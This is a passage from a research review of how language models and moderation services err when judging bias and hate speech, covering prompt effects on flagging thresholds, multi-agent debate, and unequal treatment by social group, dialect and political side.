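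Their second experiment suggests that the threshold a prompt sets for bias strongly affects how often a model flags it. They asked for the type of bias in each of the 201 biased sentences, with "none" as an option. When the prompt only listed the types, the answer was "none" for 10 sentences. When it gave a one-line definition of each type and defined "none" as "No clear bias present", the number rose to 120. With longer explanations, it fell to 43. Definitions can therefore make a model less likely to flag bias as well as more likely. However, these prompts differed in several ways, and the experiment measured only misses because it included no neutral sentences.

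Menzner and Leidner (2024) ran a cleaner test in *Experiments in News Bias Detection with Pre-Trained Neural Transformers*. They used MBIC, a collection of sentences from eight American news outlets, of which 1,018 were labeled "biased" and 533 "non-biased". Their usual prompt defined nine kinds of bias, including political, racial and gender bias. When they deleted the definitions from GPT-3.5's prompt, its false alarms fell from 460 to 344 and its misses rose from 53 to 124, so the definitions alone had led it to flag many more sentences. One plausible reason is that each kind of bias listed gives a model another basis for flagging a sentence.

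Menzner and Leidner also found that giving GPT-4 one sentence at a time, instead of blocks of ten, raised its false alarms from 138 to 415 and cut the number of biased sentences it missed from 279 to 15. Its d′ changed little (from about 1.25 to 1.41), but c fell from 0.02 to −1.47. They reported this as an improvement because the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.78 to 0.82. F1 rose because two thirds of the sentences were biased, a mix that favours a model that flags almost everything.

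They suggest that a model may judge each sentence relative to its neighbours, so a mildly slanted sentence could pass as neutral beside a heavily slanted one. But GPT-3.5 raised fewer false alarms on single sentences than on blocks (370 versus 460), so researchers cannot assume the effect will run in one direction.

### Different models under the same prompt

Prompts do not fully explain these errors, because models given identical prompts can err in opposite directions. Ashkinaze and colleagues showed this with ChatGPT 3.5, Mistral-Medium and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. They gave the models the same 300 Wikipedia sentences, half of them biased, under six prompts. All six prompts, including the one they called "minimal", stated that even slight violations count as bias.

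ChatGPT 3.5 was right 55% of the time, Mistral-Medium about 58% and GPT-4 61%, but they made different kinds of errors. Without examples in the prompt, ChatGPT 3.5 called 83% of the sentences biased. If its accuracy in those runs was close to its average, it flagged roughly 88% of the biased sentences and 78% of the neutral ones. Mistral-Medium erred significantly more often towards "neutral", even though its prompts contained the same line about slight violations. GPT-4's errors were about evenly divided. The line may lower a model's threshold, but it evidently doesn't make every model over-flag.

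Ten examples of editors' decisions reduced ChatGPT 3.5's flag rate to 59% without significantly improving its accuracy. More elaborate methods didn't improve GPT-4's accuracy much either. It was 63% with the best ordinary prompt, 64% when the model was asked to reason step by step with 20 worked examples, and 61% with a prompt the model had rewritten and refined itself.

Examples seem to help recent models more, at least on a related task. *BAIT* (2026) asked six models to identify which cognitive biases a news article might trigger in its readers. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.62 without examples and from 0.64 to 0.69 with ten. The F1 between two human annotators was 0.745. The weakest models gained most. DeepSeek-V4 improved by 22.5 points per article and Claude Opus 4.8 by 17.1, while the gains for GPT-5.6 and Mistral Medium 3.5 were not statistically significant. Three examples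 were too few to help most of the models. F1 does not show whether the examples removed false alarms or misses, but the narrower range of scores suggests that examples can reduce differences between models as well as within them.

### Facts and quotations that look like bias

Some sentences are easy for nearly every model and others are hard for nearly every model. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that the easy biased sentences tended to contain an openly subjective word, such as "brilliant" or "proud", while the hard ones generally did not. One hard example was the claim that a bill "protects americans against discrimination" based on their genetic information.

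A model that relies on such words will wrongly flag sentences that only report someone else's use of them. One sentence in the experiment reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. The models flagged it, and GPT-4's explanation treated the insult as the writer's own opinion. Mistral-Medium made the same mistake with a sentence reporting that Iran's rulers had denounced neckties as a "decadent symbol of western oppression". ChatGPT 3.5 also objected to the description of Lehi, an armed group in British-ruled Palestine, as Zionist, although the description is accurate.

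Menzner and Leidner found the same confusion in news, and also that models flagged plain facts. One model flagged a report that white nationalists had marched in Charlottesville, some with Nazi flags, because it could be seen as a negative portrayal of the group. The model also gave a bias score of 0.9 out of 1, for reinforcing gender roles, to a sentence reporting a Gallup poll in which women were still more likely than men to do the laundry and the cooking.

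Linguists call this the difference between using a word and mentioning it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) tested several language models on this distinction and found average error rates of 12% to 16% for hate speech and 14% to 37% for misinformation. Models that got the distinction wrong were also significantly more likely to misclassify counterspeech, in which someone quotes a hateful or false claim to reject it.

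A more recent system still had this problem. Joshi, Dhyani and colleagues (2026), in *MABPD*, had several copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 judge an expanded version of BABE, with 4,121 news sentences. The system raised 288 false alarms and missed 341 biased sentences. Joshi and colleagues say the false alarms came mainly from factual reports of partisan events and from neutral sentences on emotive subjects such as crimes and disasters, though they give no count for either. These false alarms occurred even though a model checks some of the system's "biased" verdicts for this kind of mistake.

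A sentence that contains "vermin" is probably more likely to be slanted than one that doesn't, so a model that flags sentences containing the word will often be right. But to judge "The minister called the protesters vermin" correctly, the model also has to account for "called", which attributes the insult to the minister.

Not all of these flags are clearly wrong. A journalist can slant an article by choosing whose insults to quote. Menzner and Leidner give another debatable example, a sentence pointing out that several senators whose homes would be affected by an end to air travel had often flown themselves, including on private jets. The reference label was "non-biased", but GPT-3.5 flagged the sentence for suggesting hypocrisy, and many readers would agree with the model.

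### What one text cannot show

Missed bias often has no telltale word. Joshi and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100 of their system's misses by hand. They attributed 46% to omission, 32% to the selection of sources, and 22% to subtle wording that affects how believable a claim seems.

Suppose a newspaper reports, "The council approved the stadium after hearing from the developer." This is a fair summary if only the developer spoke at the meeting, but it leaves out something important if forty residents also spoke against the plan. A model that sees only the sentence can't be right in both cases, and a better prompt can't solve this. Lowering the threshold for flagging would catch the biased version but also flag the fair one.

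To detect an omission, a model needs something to compare the text with. It may know about a famous event from its training, but it is unlikely to know who spoke at last night's council meeting. *Data-Augmented and Retrieval-Augmented Context Enrichment in Chinese Media Bias Detection* (2023) defines omission as leaving out a person or group who was involved in the event and whom other articles cover. Zhukova, Ruas and colleagues (2023), in *What's in the News?*, propose looking for omission and source selection together, partly by tracing which passages outlets reuse from one another.

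The same limit applies to Wikipedia. In *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia*, Johnson, Liou and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the Wikimedia Foundation, explain that the neutrality policy covers more than wording. It also requires due weight, which means covering each viewpoint in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. An article on the Earth, for example, does not need to give equal space to the belief that it is flat. Because the right proportions depend on the sources, they conclude that neutrality "cannot be evaluated in isolation". They add that a single edit may look biased and still make the whole article more balanced.

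The 46% figure is only a rough guide. Joshi and colleagues sorted single sentences averaging 31 words, so they had to infer what was missing, and they report no measure of how consistently they did so. Because of the sample size, the true share could also be about ten percentage points higher or lower. BABE is mostly a test of wording, so it may contain less omission than ordinary news.

In *Zero-Shot versus Fine-Tuned Transformers for Sentence-Level Media Bias Detection*, Fahs, Berjawi and Khatoun (2026) trained small language models on BABE and tested them on BASIL, a set of 300 articles in which the New York Times, Fox News and the Huffington Post each cover the same 100 events. BASIL's labels include biased selection of facts as well as biased wording. The models scored 15 to 21 points lower on BASIL than on BABE. Fahs and colleagues warn against blaming any single cause, because the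 two collections also differ in subject matter and in how people labelled them.

Asking a model to look for missing context in a single text can also produce false alarms. Menzner and Leidner's prompt defined several kinds of bias that depend on context. One sentence in their data reported a study of how microbes in a worm's gut help it digest plastic. Llama 2 called the sentence biased for not mentioning other research, although almost any sentence leaves that out. When Menzner and Leidner removed the definitions of three context-dependent kinds of bias from GPT-3.5's prompt, false alarms fell from 460 to 426, but misses rose from 53 to 80.

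### Medical sentences

Specialised subjects may cause further errors, but there is little evidence so far. Ahamed and colleagues used keywords to group their 400 sentences by subject. In Sonnet's best run, its labels differed from the reference labels on 64.3% of the medical sentences, compared with 27.2% of the political sentences and 31% overall. The researchers suggest that the model mistakes confident clinical language for bias and misses value judgements in medical writing.

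The model was wrong on nine of the 14 medical sentences, with four false alarms and five misses. If its true error rate on medical text were 31%, it would make nine or more errors on 14 sentences about once in a hundred tries. That would be fairly strong evidence of a higher rate if medicine had been the only subject tested, but there were nine groups, and one of them had to have the highest rate. The data are compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 85%. Keyword matching is also crude, since a sentence about the treatment of prisoners would count as medical if "treatment" was on the list. The published rates also contain at least one mistake, because no whole number of errors on nine legal sentences gives 31.4%.

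Still, medical text may be different. Johnson and colleagues note that English Wikipedia has stricter sourcing standards for biomedical articles, and that editors may leave decisions on a topic to those who specialise in it. A general prompt about neutral wording does not include those standards. Testing this would take a few hundred medical sentences, preferably labelled by editors who work on medical articles.

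### Does debate between models help?

Some researchers try to reduce errors by having several models, or several copies of one model, debate a text. Each model or copy with its own instructions is called an agent. The agents typically answer separately, read one another's answers and then answer again, sometimes for several rounds.

In the system that Joshi and colleagues built, one agent looks for biased language, another collects evidence such as loaded phrases and unsupported claims, and a third examines how the sentence frames its subject. A formula combines their findings into a score. The system calls the sentence neutral if the score is very low, and biased if the score is high and the other agents support the verdict. It sends only unclear cases to debate.

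In the debate, each agent submits a verdict, up to five quotations from the text, its confidence, and the counterargument it expects. The system then gives the verdict a weight:

weight = role weight × confidence × evidence factor

Each agent's verdict is weighted by multiplying its role weight, its confidence and an evidence factor. The role weight is 0.5 for the bias agent and 0.25 for each of the others. The evidence factor for a "biased" verdict is 0 with no quotation, 0.6 with one, 0.85 with two and 1 with three or more. A "neutral" verdict gets 0.6 even with no quotation. In an example from the paper, the bias agent returns "biased" with a confidence of 0.8 and three quotations, for a weight of 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.4. The evidence agent also returns "biased", with a weight of about 0.15, and the framing agent returns "neutral" with a weight of 0.15. "Biased" wins with about 79% of the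 total weight. A final check can change a "biased" verdict to "neutral" but not the reverse. Because the agents do not reply to one another, this is closer to a weighted vote than to an ordinary debate.

Joshi and colleagues compared the full system with two simpler versions on all 4,121 sentences. The last two columns follow from their counts.

| Version | Misses (of 2,299) | False alarms (of 1,822) | d′ | c |
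|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias agent alone | 1,057 | 136 | 1.54 | 0.67 |
| Three agents, no debate | 792 | 112 | 1.94 | 0.57 |
| Three agents with debate | 341 | 288 | 2.05 | −0.02 |

Adding the other two agents reduced both misses and false alarms, which a change of threshold alone cannot do. By contrast, the debate step removed 451 misses but added 176 false alarms, and d′ barely changed. With its own d′ and the full system's threshold, the version without debate would have had about 369 misses and 311 false alarms, which is close to the results with debate.

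Joshi and colleagues credit the improvement to structured deliberation. But removing the debate also leaves unclear cases to cautious rules that rarely flag them, so their comparison does not separate the effect of deliberation from the effect of flagging more. They acknowledge that a stricter test would keep the agents' answers fixed and change only how the system combines them, for example by majority vote. They could not run this test because they had not stored the individual answers and the model version they used is no longer available.

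Their comparison with another model supports the same conclusion. On a 1,000-sentence subset, a single Qwen-3.5 model had a recall of 69.9% and a precision of 93.5%, which implies about 27 false alarms and a d′ of about 2.07. The full debate system had 62 false alarms and a d′ of about 1.98. It was more accurate (83.5% against 80.5%) because it missed fewer biased sentences, but the single model distinguished biased sentences from neutral ones at least as well and had a stricter threshold for flagging. The debate system also uses nearly seven times as much text per sentence as its own single-agent version.

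The rule about quotations stops an agent from inventing evidence, because the system checks that the quoted words appear in the text. But an agent that suspects an omission has nothing to quote, so its verdict has no weight unless it can find some other fault. The rule also doesn't stop an agent from wrongly flagging reported speech, because an insult that the text attributes to someone else still passes the check.

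Theory gives only limited grounds for expecting ordinary debate to do better. *Debate or Vote* (2025) models agents that update their beliefs by counting their neighbours' answers. An agent's belief in the correct answer may go up or down in any round, but its expected value stays the same, so most of the benefit comes from taking a majority vote, which needs no debate. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses this result alongside a proof that debate can beat the initial vote under different assumptions. One such condition, identified in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), is that agents give more weight to confident answers and that confident answers are more often correct. In experiments, *When Debate Helps* (2026) found little gain over voting with one small Qwen model and a persistent gain with a newer one.

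These theories assume that each question has one correct answer, which is less clear for bias. They also do not solve the problem of shared blind spots. Three copies of one model may all mistake a quotation for the author's opinion, and none of them can detect what a journalist left out.

A threshold that works on one collection may not work on another. Joshi and colleagues ran their system with the same settings on 644 news articles that people had labelled for extreme partisanship. Recall was 88.8%, slightly higher than on BABE, but precision fell to 61.4%. The system flagged about a third of the articles that were not extremely partisan, twice its false positive rate on BABE.

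## Different thresholds for different social groups

A model may apply different standards when judging whether a text is prejudiced, depending on which group the text is about. Researchers can test for this with a group swap, in which they change only the group named in a sentence. If a model flags "All Catholics are a drain on the system" but not "All Lutherans are a drain on the system", the name must have made the difference.

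### One sentence, 125 groups

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) built over 1.3 million sentences from interchangeable parts. Each hateful sentence starts with "all" or "some", names one of 125 groups, and adds one of about 55 hostile phrases, such as "are a plague on society". Most continue with one of 70 endings, ranging from vague hostility to calls for violence. About 960,000 of the sentences are hateful, 320,000 are positive and 60,000 are neutral. The groups include races, religions, age groups, occupations and political labels, and some of the names are slurs.

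Seven systems scored the sentences. Four were general-purpose models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), prompted to give a yes-or-no verdict and a rating from 1 to 10. Two were moderation endpoints from OpenAI and Mistral, which screen text and return a verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1. The seventh, Google's Perspective API, is an older screening service and returned only a score.

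On a common scale from 0 to 1, the average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective API to 0.943 for Mistral's endpoint. The scores measure different things, so Mistral's endpoint wasn't necessarily nearly twice as strict. For example, a mildly hateful sentence can get a high score for confidence that it is hateful but a low score for severity.

The difference in scales also affects the most striking comparison in the study. For identical hateful sentences about "woke people", Mistral's endpoint gave an average score of 0.943 and OpenAI's gave 0.417. But Mistral's endpoint also averaged 0.943 across all groups, so its score for "woke people" was typical. OpenAI's score was unusually low, since its endpoint averaged at least 0.583 overall. Comparing two groups within each system avoids the problem of different scales.

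| System | "Woke people" | "Christians" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral endpoint | 0.943 | 0.970 | 0.027 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 | 0.065 |
| Perspective API | 0.508 | 0.588 | 0.080 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 | 0.104 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 | 0.124 |
| OpenAI endpoint | 0.417 | 0.814 | 0.397 |

All six systems scored hostility towards Christians higher, but the difference was very large only for OpenAI's endpoint. Across all seven systems, average scores were highest for hateful sentences about sexual orientation (0.822), race (0.786) and gender (0.769), and lowest for those about education (0.557) and interest groups such as animal rights activists (0.500).

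Some of these differences are reasonable. Fasching and Lelkes define hate speech as disparaging people for protected characteristics such as race or gender, which would exclude many of their own sentences. For example, "All Nazis are evil" is not hate speech under that definition, so a low score for it would be correct. The same words can also mean different things when applied to different groups. "Need to go back to where they came from" is familiar abuse when aimed at immigrants but makes little sense for Boomers. Equal scores for all 125 groups would therefore be the wrong target.

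### Unequal scores and unequal cut-offs

A system can treat groups unequally by giving higher scores to sentences about one group or by using a lower cut-off for them. Suppose a system flags anything that scores above 0.40. If the same insult scores 0.45 when aimed at one group and 0.35 when aimed at another, the system flags only the first. A system that scores both insults at 0.40 but uses a cut-off of 0.35 for the first group and 0.45 for the second produces the same verdicts.

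To separate these possibilities, Fasching and Lelkes fitted a logistic curve for each group, which estimates how likely a system is to flag a sentence with a given score:

probability of a flag = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × score))

Fitting a and b to the system's verdicts gives the threshold, −a/b, which is the score at which the probability reaches 50%. In the general-purpose models, the threshold varied by group. Mistral Large's was about 0.4 for Christians and "woke people", about 0.5 for Asians and above 0.6 for slurs against Black people. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the threshold for one severe anti-Black slur was effectively zero.

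The estimate of zero is weak because Claude gave the hateful sentences containing this slur the maximum average score, which left little or no variation for estimating where it would have stopped flagging. The prompt also asked for the verdict before the rating, so the models did not simply compare a finished rating with a cut-off. The curves describe how verdicts and ratings were related, and group-specific thresholds mean that the same rating, such as 5 out of 10, accompanied a "yes" more often for some groups than for others.

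The two endpoints had fixed cut-offs, about 0.63 for Mistral and 0.40 for OpenAI, so any inequality in their verdicts came from the scores. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) makes the same point with a tool that lets users move the cut-off. An older classifier scored African American English as 1.8 times more toxic on average than standard American English, so a single cut-off would flag speakers of African American English more often.

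### False alarms in harmless sentences

Over-flagging has to be measured on the positive sentences, because a system that scores every hateful sentence near 1 may simply have high recall. On positive sentences without slurs, most systems averaged below 0.02, but Mistral's endpoint and Perspective API averaged around 0.1.

Fasching and Lelkes call these figures false positive rates, though they are average scores. The fixed cut-offs limit how high the actual rates can be. If scores average 0.1, no more than about 16% of them can exceed 0.63, because a larger share would push the average above 0.1. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's endpoint flagged at most about 5% of these sentences. The actual rates could be much lower.

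Some of the high scores for positive sentences may be correct. Mistral's endpoint scored praise of white nationalists and Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99 on average, while OpenAI's averages were 0.02 and 0.03. Many people would consider "All KKK members are great people" hateful, so Mistral's score may be right and OpenAI's may be under-flagging. The evidence of over-flagging is clearer for praise of blind people and white-collar workers, which Mistral's endpoint scored above 0.1 on average. Perspective API gave praise of "stupid people" an average score of 0.596, presumably because of the word "stupid".

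These results suggest that Mistral's endpoint and Perspective API rely heavily on a group's name, whereas OpenAI's endpoint relies more on whether the sentence is friendly. The difference is even clearer in sentences that combine a slur with praise, such as "All [slur] are great people". With a slur against Black people, averages ranged from 0.855 to 0.998 for Claude and from 0.018 to 0.142 for OpenAI's endpoint. A system can flag harmless mentions of a group if it relies on the name, or miss contempt in a cheerful sentence if it relies on sentiment.

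Other tests have found both kinds of error. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs*, a 2026 replication of an earlier benchmark, found that Perspective API correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people but wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, a precision of about 15%. One text that detectors wrongly flagged began "Gay people are awesome". *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, 2025) found that models flagged a personal name and a misspelling of "likes" because both resembled an antisemitic slur.

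*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial services on several collections, including one in which much of the hatred is implied. On that collection, Perspective API and Google's Natural Language API had almost the same accuracy (about 62%) but made different errors. Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful statements and flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones, while Google's service missed 35.5% and flagged 39.1%. Perspective was much better at telling the two kinds of statement apart (a d′ of about 1.57, compared with 0.65 for Google's service), but its cut-off was too high for implied hatred.

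Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. Hartmann and colleagues also ran group swaps, replacing a minority group's name with a majority group's. Across the services, the word "gay" raised scores by an average of 0.24, compared with 0.05 for "LGBTQ+". The choice of words in a swap therefore affects how much bias a study finds, even when the words name overlapping groups.

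### Group swaps on newer models

The systems in these studies include Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are several generations old, and Perspective API, which Google is retiring. The published averages and thresholds are therefore a poor guide to current systems, but newer models still treat social groups differently.

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four recent models from Chinese developers in September 2026. They used 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a hate-speech test with human-checked labels, and filled each one with seven groups. For every group, they calculated

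excess error = error rate for the group − average error rate for the other six groups

using the same templates throughout. All four models had a balanced accuracy above 95%, but some missed hatred of women more often than hatred of other groups. The excess was 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 Preview, 4.4 for DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 for GLM-5.3-Flash. Changing only the group changed the verdict on 10.5% of Hy4's hateful templates, but on just 0.9% of those judged by MiniMax M3.1 Flash, so large differences are not inevitable.

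The models' explanations suggest a reason. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of one individual, but treated the same sentence about trans people as an attack on a group. It drew a similar contrast in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed hatred of women. These explanations show that Hy4's stated standard changed, but they may not reveal what caused its verdicts.

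Part of the difference may come from ordinary English. "That woman" is a common way to refer to someone, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to a characteristic the speaker could have left out, so a careful reader might see more group hostility in the second phrase. This explanation is less convincing for "Women are just so sickening", which is plainly about women in general and which Hy4 also missed.

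Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt did not close the gap, even though the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. Hy4's excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points, a change small enough to be chance. Its excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points because the definition does not mention immigration status and the model treated immigrants as unprotected. Anyone who lists protected groups in a prompt should check how the list affects results for groups it leaves out.

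GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. But eight of the 13 false positives about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, insults that members of the targeted group use among themselves, and HateCheck includes these for only some groups. When the groups were compared on identical templates, the excess fell to 3.6 percentage points, or three or four sentences out of 96. Comparing raw false positive rates between groups can therefore exaggerate bias when the texts about one group are harder to judge.

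Template sentences make this kind of control possible, but they are short, blunt and unlike most of what people write. That may explain why ten different prompts hardly changed each model's verdicts in Fasching and Lelkes's study, whereas the choice of prompt could double the number of flags on Wikipedia sentences. Templates also leave out coded language and conversational context. The 2025 study also had no human ratings of its sentences, but the Annenberg School for Communication reports that Fasching and Lelkes are now comparing the systems' verdicts with human judgements.

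### Who is speaking

The speaker's identity can also change a model's verdict. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024) took 3,000 online sentences, 600 of them hateful, and marked the speaker as African American, British, Indian, Jamaican or Singaporean. In one version, they stated the ethnicity with a phrase such as "The Indian person said", followed by the sentence in quotation marks. In the other, they had a small Llama model rewrite the sentence in the relevant dialect. They then counted how often each model changed its verdict from the one it gave the original sentence. The ranges below cover the five ethnicities.

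| Model | Verdicts changed, ethnicity stated | Verdicts changed, dialect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.8–2.3% | 7.7–10.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.0–3.7% | 8.9–12.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.5–13.3% | 20.0–23.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4–24.0% | 12.1–15.3% |

These rates do not measure prejudice directly, because putting a sentence in quotation marks turns it into reported speech, which can properly change the verdict whoever the speaker is. Comparing speakers of different ethnicities within the same frame is more informative. With Llama 3 8B, 24.0% of verdicts changed when the speaker was African American and 12.7% when the speaker was British. With GPT-4 Turbo, the difference was only half a percentage point.

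The dialect results are harder to interpret because the rewriting sometimes changed the meaning. In one example, the British version turned a wish to "shoot" some children into a suggestion that a "bashing" would sort them out. The Llama model also returned a refusal instead of a rewrite in about 2.5% of cases. British dialect changed GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts slightly more often than African American dialect did (10.5% against 8.5%), which suggests that much of the effect came from rewriting in general. The study did not include a group of sentences reworded in standard English, so the size of that general effect can't be measured. Malik and colleagues are also inconsistent about whether the changes mostly added or removed flags.

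*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 finding that hate-speech classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive when they were written in African American English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reviews evidence that language models describe African Americans positively when a prompt mentions race but still judge them negatively when only dialect suggests their race. A test that only names the speaker's ethnicity could therefore miss prejudice that appears when dialect is the only clue.

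Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, controlled better for unusual wording. They studied filters that screen requests to image generators, so their results are only indirect evidence about bias judgements. They rewrote 4,616 requests in five English dialects. One open-source filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless requests in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. To check whether any odd-looking text would be wrongly flagged more often, they added typos to the standard requests until these differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did. The effect of dialect was up to 28 percentage points larger than that of typos.

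But the same filter flagged fewer harmless requests in Jamaican English than in standard English, and OpenAI's moderation endpoint caught harmful requests 3 to 5 percentage points less often when they were in African American or Jamaican English. Dialect speakers may therefore face more false alarms from one system and get less protection from another.

*Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2024) reports that three small models judged toxicity in 60 language varieties with dialect consistency averaging between 92% and 98.5%. Dialect consistency compares a model's overall accuracy in a dialect with its accuracy in the standard language. If a dialect adds ten errors and removes ten others, the score is still 100%, so high consistency is compatible with the changes that Malik and colleagues counted. High consistency is also less impressive here because the models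 matched the human labels only about 49% of the time.

### Reclaimed slurs

Whether a reclaimed slur should be flagged may depend on who is speaking. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 300 posts containing the n-word, the f-word (an anti-gay slur) or the b-word (an insult for women). Members of the targeted communities decided whether they would want a moderation system to report each post, first assuming that the author belonged to their community and then assuming the author did not.

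For the n-word, Perspective API's scores were much closer to annotators' answers when they imagined an outsider writing the post than when they imagined a Black author. The average gap between the score and the share of annotators who wanted the post reported was 0.42 for a Black author and 0.14 for an outsider. For the b-word, the gaps were similar, at 0.18 for an in-group author and 0.22 for an outsider. When annotators' answers depend on who wrote the post, a score based only on the text can't match both sets of answers.

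Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, used the same posts to test whether four general-purpose models and four moderation systems could tell reclaimed slurs from derogatory ones. Overall agreement with the majority human label was low, with kappa between −0.10 and 0.30. Agreement was highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word, where almost every system scored below zero. Chance and Chang conclude that the systems do worst on language reclaimed within Black communities.

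The human labels make this conclusion uncertain. Agreement among annotators on whether a slur was reclaimed, measured by alpha, was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word. The systems did worst on the n-word, where annotators agreed no more often than chance, so even a careful reader could not be expected to match those labels. The results for WildGuard, a moderation system for chatbot conversations, are stronger evidence of over-flagging. It flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one, so it barely distinguished between them.

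Telling a system to allow reclaimed language can reduce false flags, but it also makes the system less likely to catch real abuse. Chance and Chang added a line to the policy of Google's ShieldGemma stating that reclaimed language was not a violation. The model's average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang attribute the improvement to a general drop in scores, although the larger drop for reclaimed posts suggests that the model also separated the two groups slightly better.

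Another approach is to estimate which social group a post's author belongs to. In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) used Italian and Spanish tweets and their authors' profiles to estimate whether each author belonged to the LGBTQ+ community, then gave these estimates to a classifier. The classifier performed about as well as a strong one that didn't use them. A platform using this method would have to guess whether its users are LGBTQ+, with no clear improvement in accuracy to justify doing so.

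## When errors favour one political side

A model can also apply different standards to the political left and right. Suppose it labels 60 of 100 left-leaning articles "center", but only 40 of 100 right-leaning ones. It under-flags both sides, but someone who trusted its labels would conclude that the right-leaning press is much more slanted than the left-leaning press.

### Two indices of political lean

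Lin and colleagues, whose study appeared as a preprint in 2024 and at the COLING conference in January 2025, proposed two numbers to measure this imbalance. They call each one a Bias Tendency Index (BTI):

BTI-1 = share of left articles called center − share of right articles called center

BTI-2 = share of center articles called right − share of center articles called left

In the example above, BTI-1 is 0.60 − 0.40, or 0.20. The reasoning is that a left-leaning reader sees left-leaning articles as ordinary and centrist ones as slightly right-wing. A positive value therefore suggests that a model leans left, and a negative value suggests that it leans right.

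Lin and colleagues first tested a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 on FlipBias, which contains 1,022 sets of three articles about the same event, one each from the left, center and right. If "left" and "right" both count as flags, the model's precision was 89% and its recall was 15%. It called 60.5% of the left-leaning articles "center" and, based on its BTI-1 of 0.06, about 54.5% of the right-leaning ones. That gap, about 61 of the 1,022 articles on each side, is probably too large to be chance. But the model missed about 85% of the slanted articles, so its high threshold for flagging mattered far more than its lean.

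BTI-1 also does not account for the answer "uncertain", which the prompt allowed. The published figures imply that GPT-3.5 gave this answer for roughly a quarter of the slanted articles. If it gave this answer more often for articles slanted towards one side, BTI-1 would not measure that difference.

The table gives results for five models and three modified versions of GPT-3.5. The false positive rates follow from precision and recall because a third of the articles are from the center.

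| Model | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | BTI-1 | BTI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 89.0% | 15.4% | 4% | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4 | 85.1% | 30.3% | 11% | 0.06 | −0.04 |
| Llama 2 | 72.7% | 47.1% | 35% | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Vicuna | 68.0% | 19.1% | 18% | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Mistral | 69.9% | 84.2% | 73% | 0.00 | −0.57 |
| GPT-3.5, asked to be unbiased | 91.9% | 6.7% | 1% | 0.01 | 0.00 |
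| GPT-3.5, retrained on left articles | 66.7% | 100% | 100% | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| GPT-3.5, retrained on an equal mix | 68.6% | 89.9% | 82% | 0.00 | −0.68 |

GPT-4 caught twice as many slanted articles as GPT-3.5 because it had a lower threshold for flagging articles, not because it was better at telling slanted articles from centrist ones (its d′ was about 0.73, compared with 0.75 for GPT-3.5). Vicuna flagged slanted and centrist articles almost equally often, so its small BTI values aren't evidence that it is fair.

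Mistral had a BTI-1 of zero, yet it called about 65% of the center articles "left" and only 8% "right". Lin and colleagues interpret this as a right-leaning tendency. Mistral may instead have tended to answer "left" regardless of the article, as some models tend to answer "No". Mistral and Llama 2 refused to answer or wrote something irrelevant in about 20% of cases.

The retrained models show how misleading the indices can be. Lin and colleagues retrained GPT-3.5 on 300 articles that all had the label "left". Its recall rose to 100%, so it flagged every left-leaning and right-leaning article. Its BTI-2 was −1.00, which is only possible if a model calls every center article "left", so it flagged all of those too. It had probably learned to answer "left" to everything. Its precision was 66.7%, the share of slanted articles in FlipBias.

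This useless model never answered "center", so it flagged every article as slanted. That gave it a perfect BTI-1 and, because two thirds of the articles were slanted, the highest F1 score in the comparison, 80%. After retraining on equal numbers of left, center and right articles, the model still flagged 82% of the center articles, nearly all of them as "left".

Asking GPT-3.5 to make sure its answer was unbiased reduced BTI-1 from 0.06 to 0.01. Lin and colleagues describe this method as very effective, but recall also fell from 15.4% to 6.7%, while d′ stayed at about 0.76. The prompt made the model flag even fewer articles, which left little room for a difference between the sides.

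The lean also varied across the 152 topics that Lin and colleagues identified in FlipBias. BTI-1 was 0.31 for articles on President Obama's policies and −0.58 for media coverage of the Trump administration. The typical topic had only about 82 articles. If these were evenly divided between the three labels, several topics would differ from the average by more than 0.25 through chance alone. Among the published extremes, only the figure for Trump coverage is clearly too far from the average to be due to chance.

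### Why uneven errors need not mean a lean

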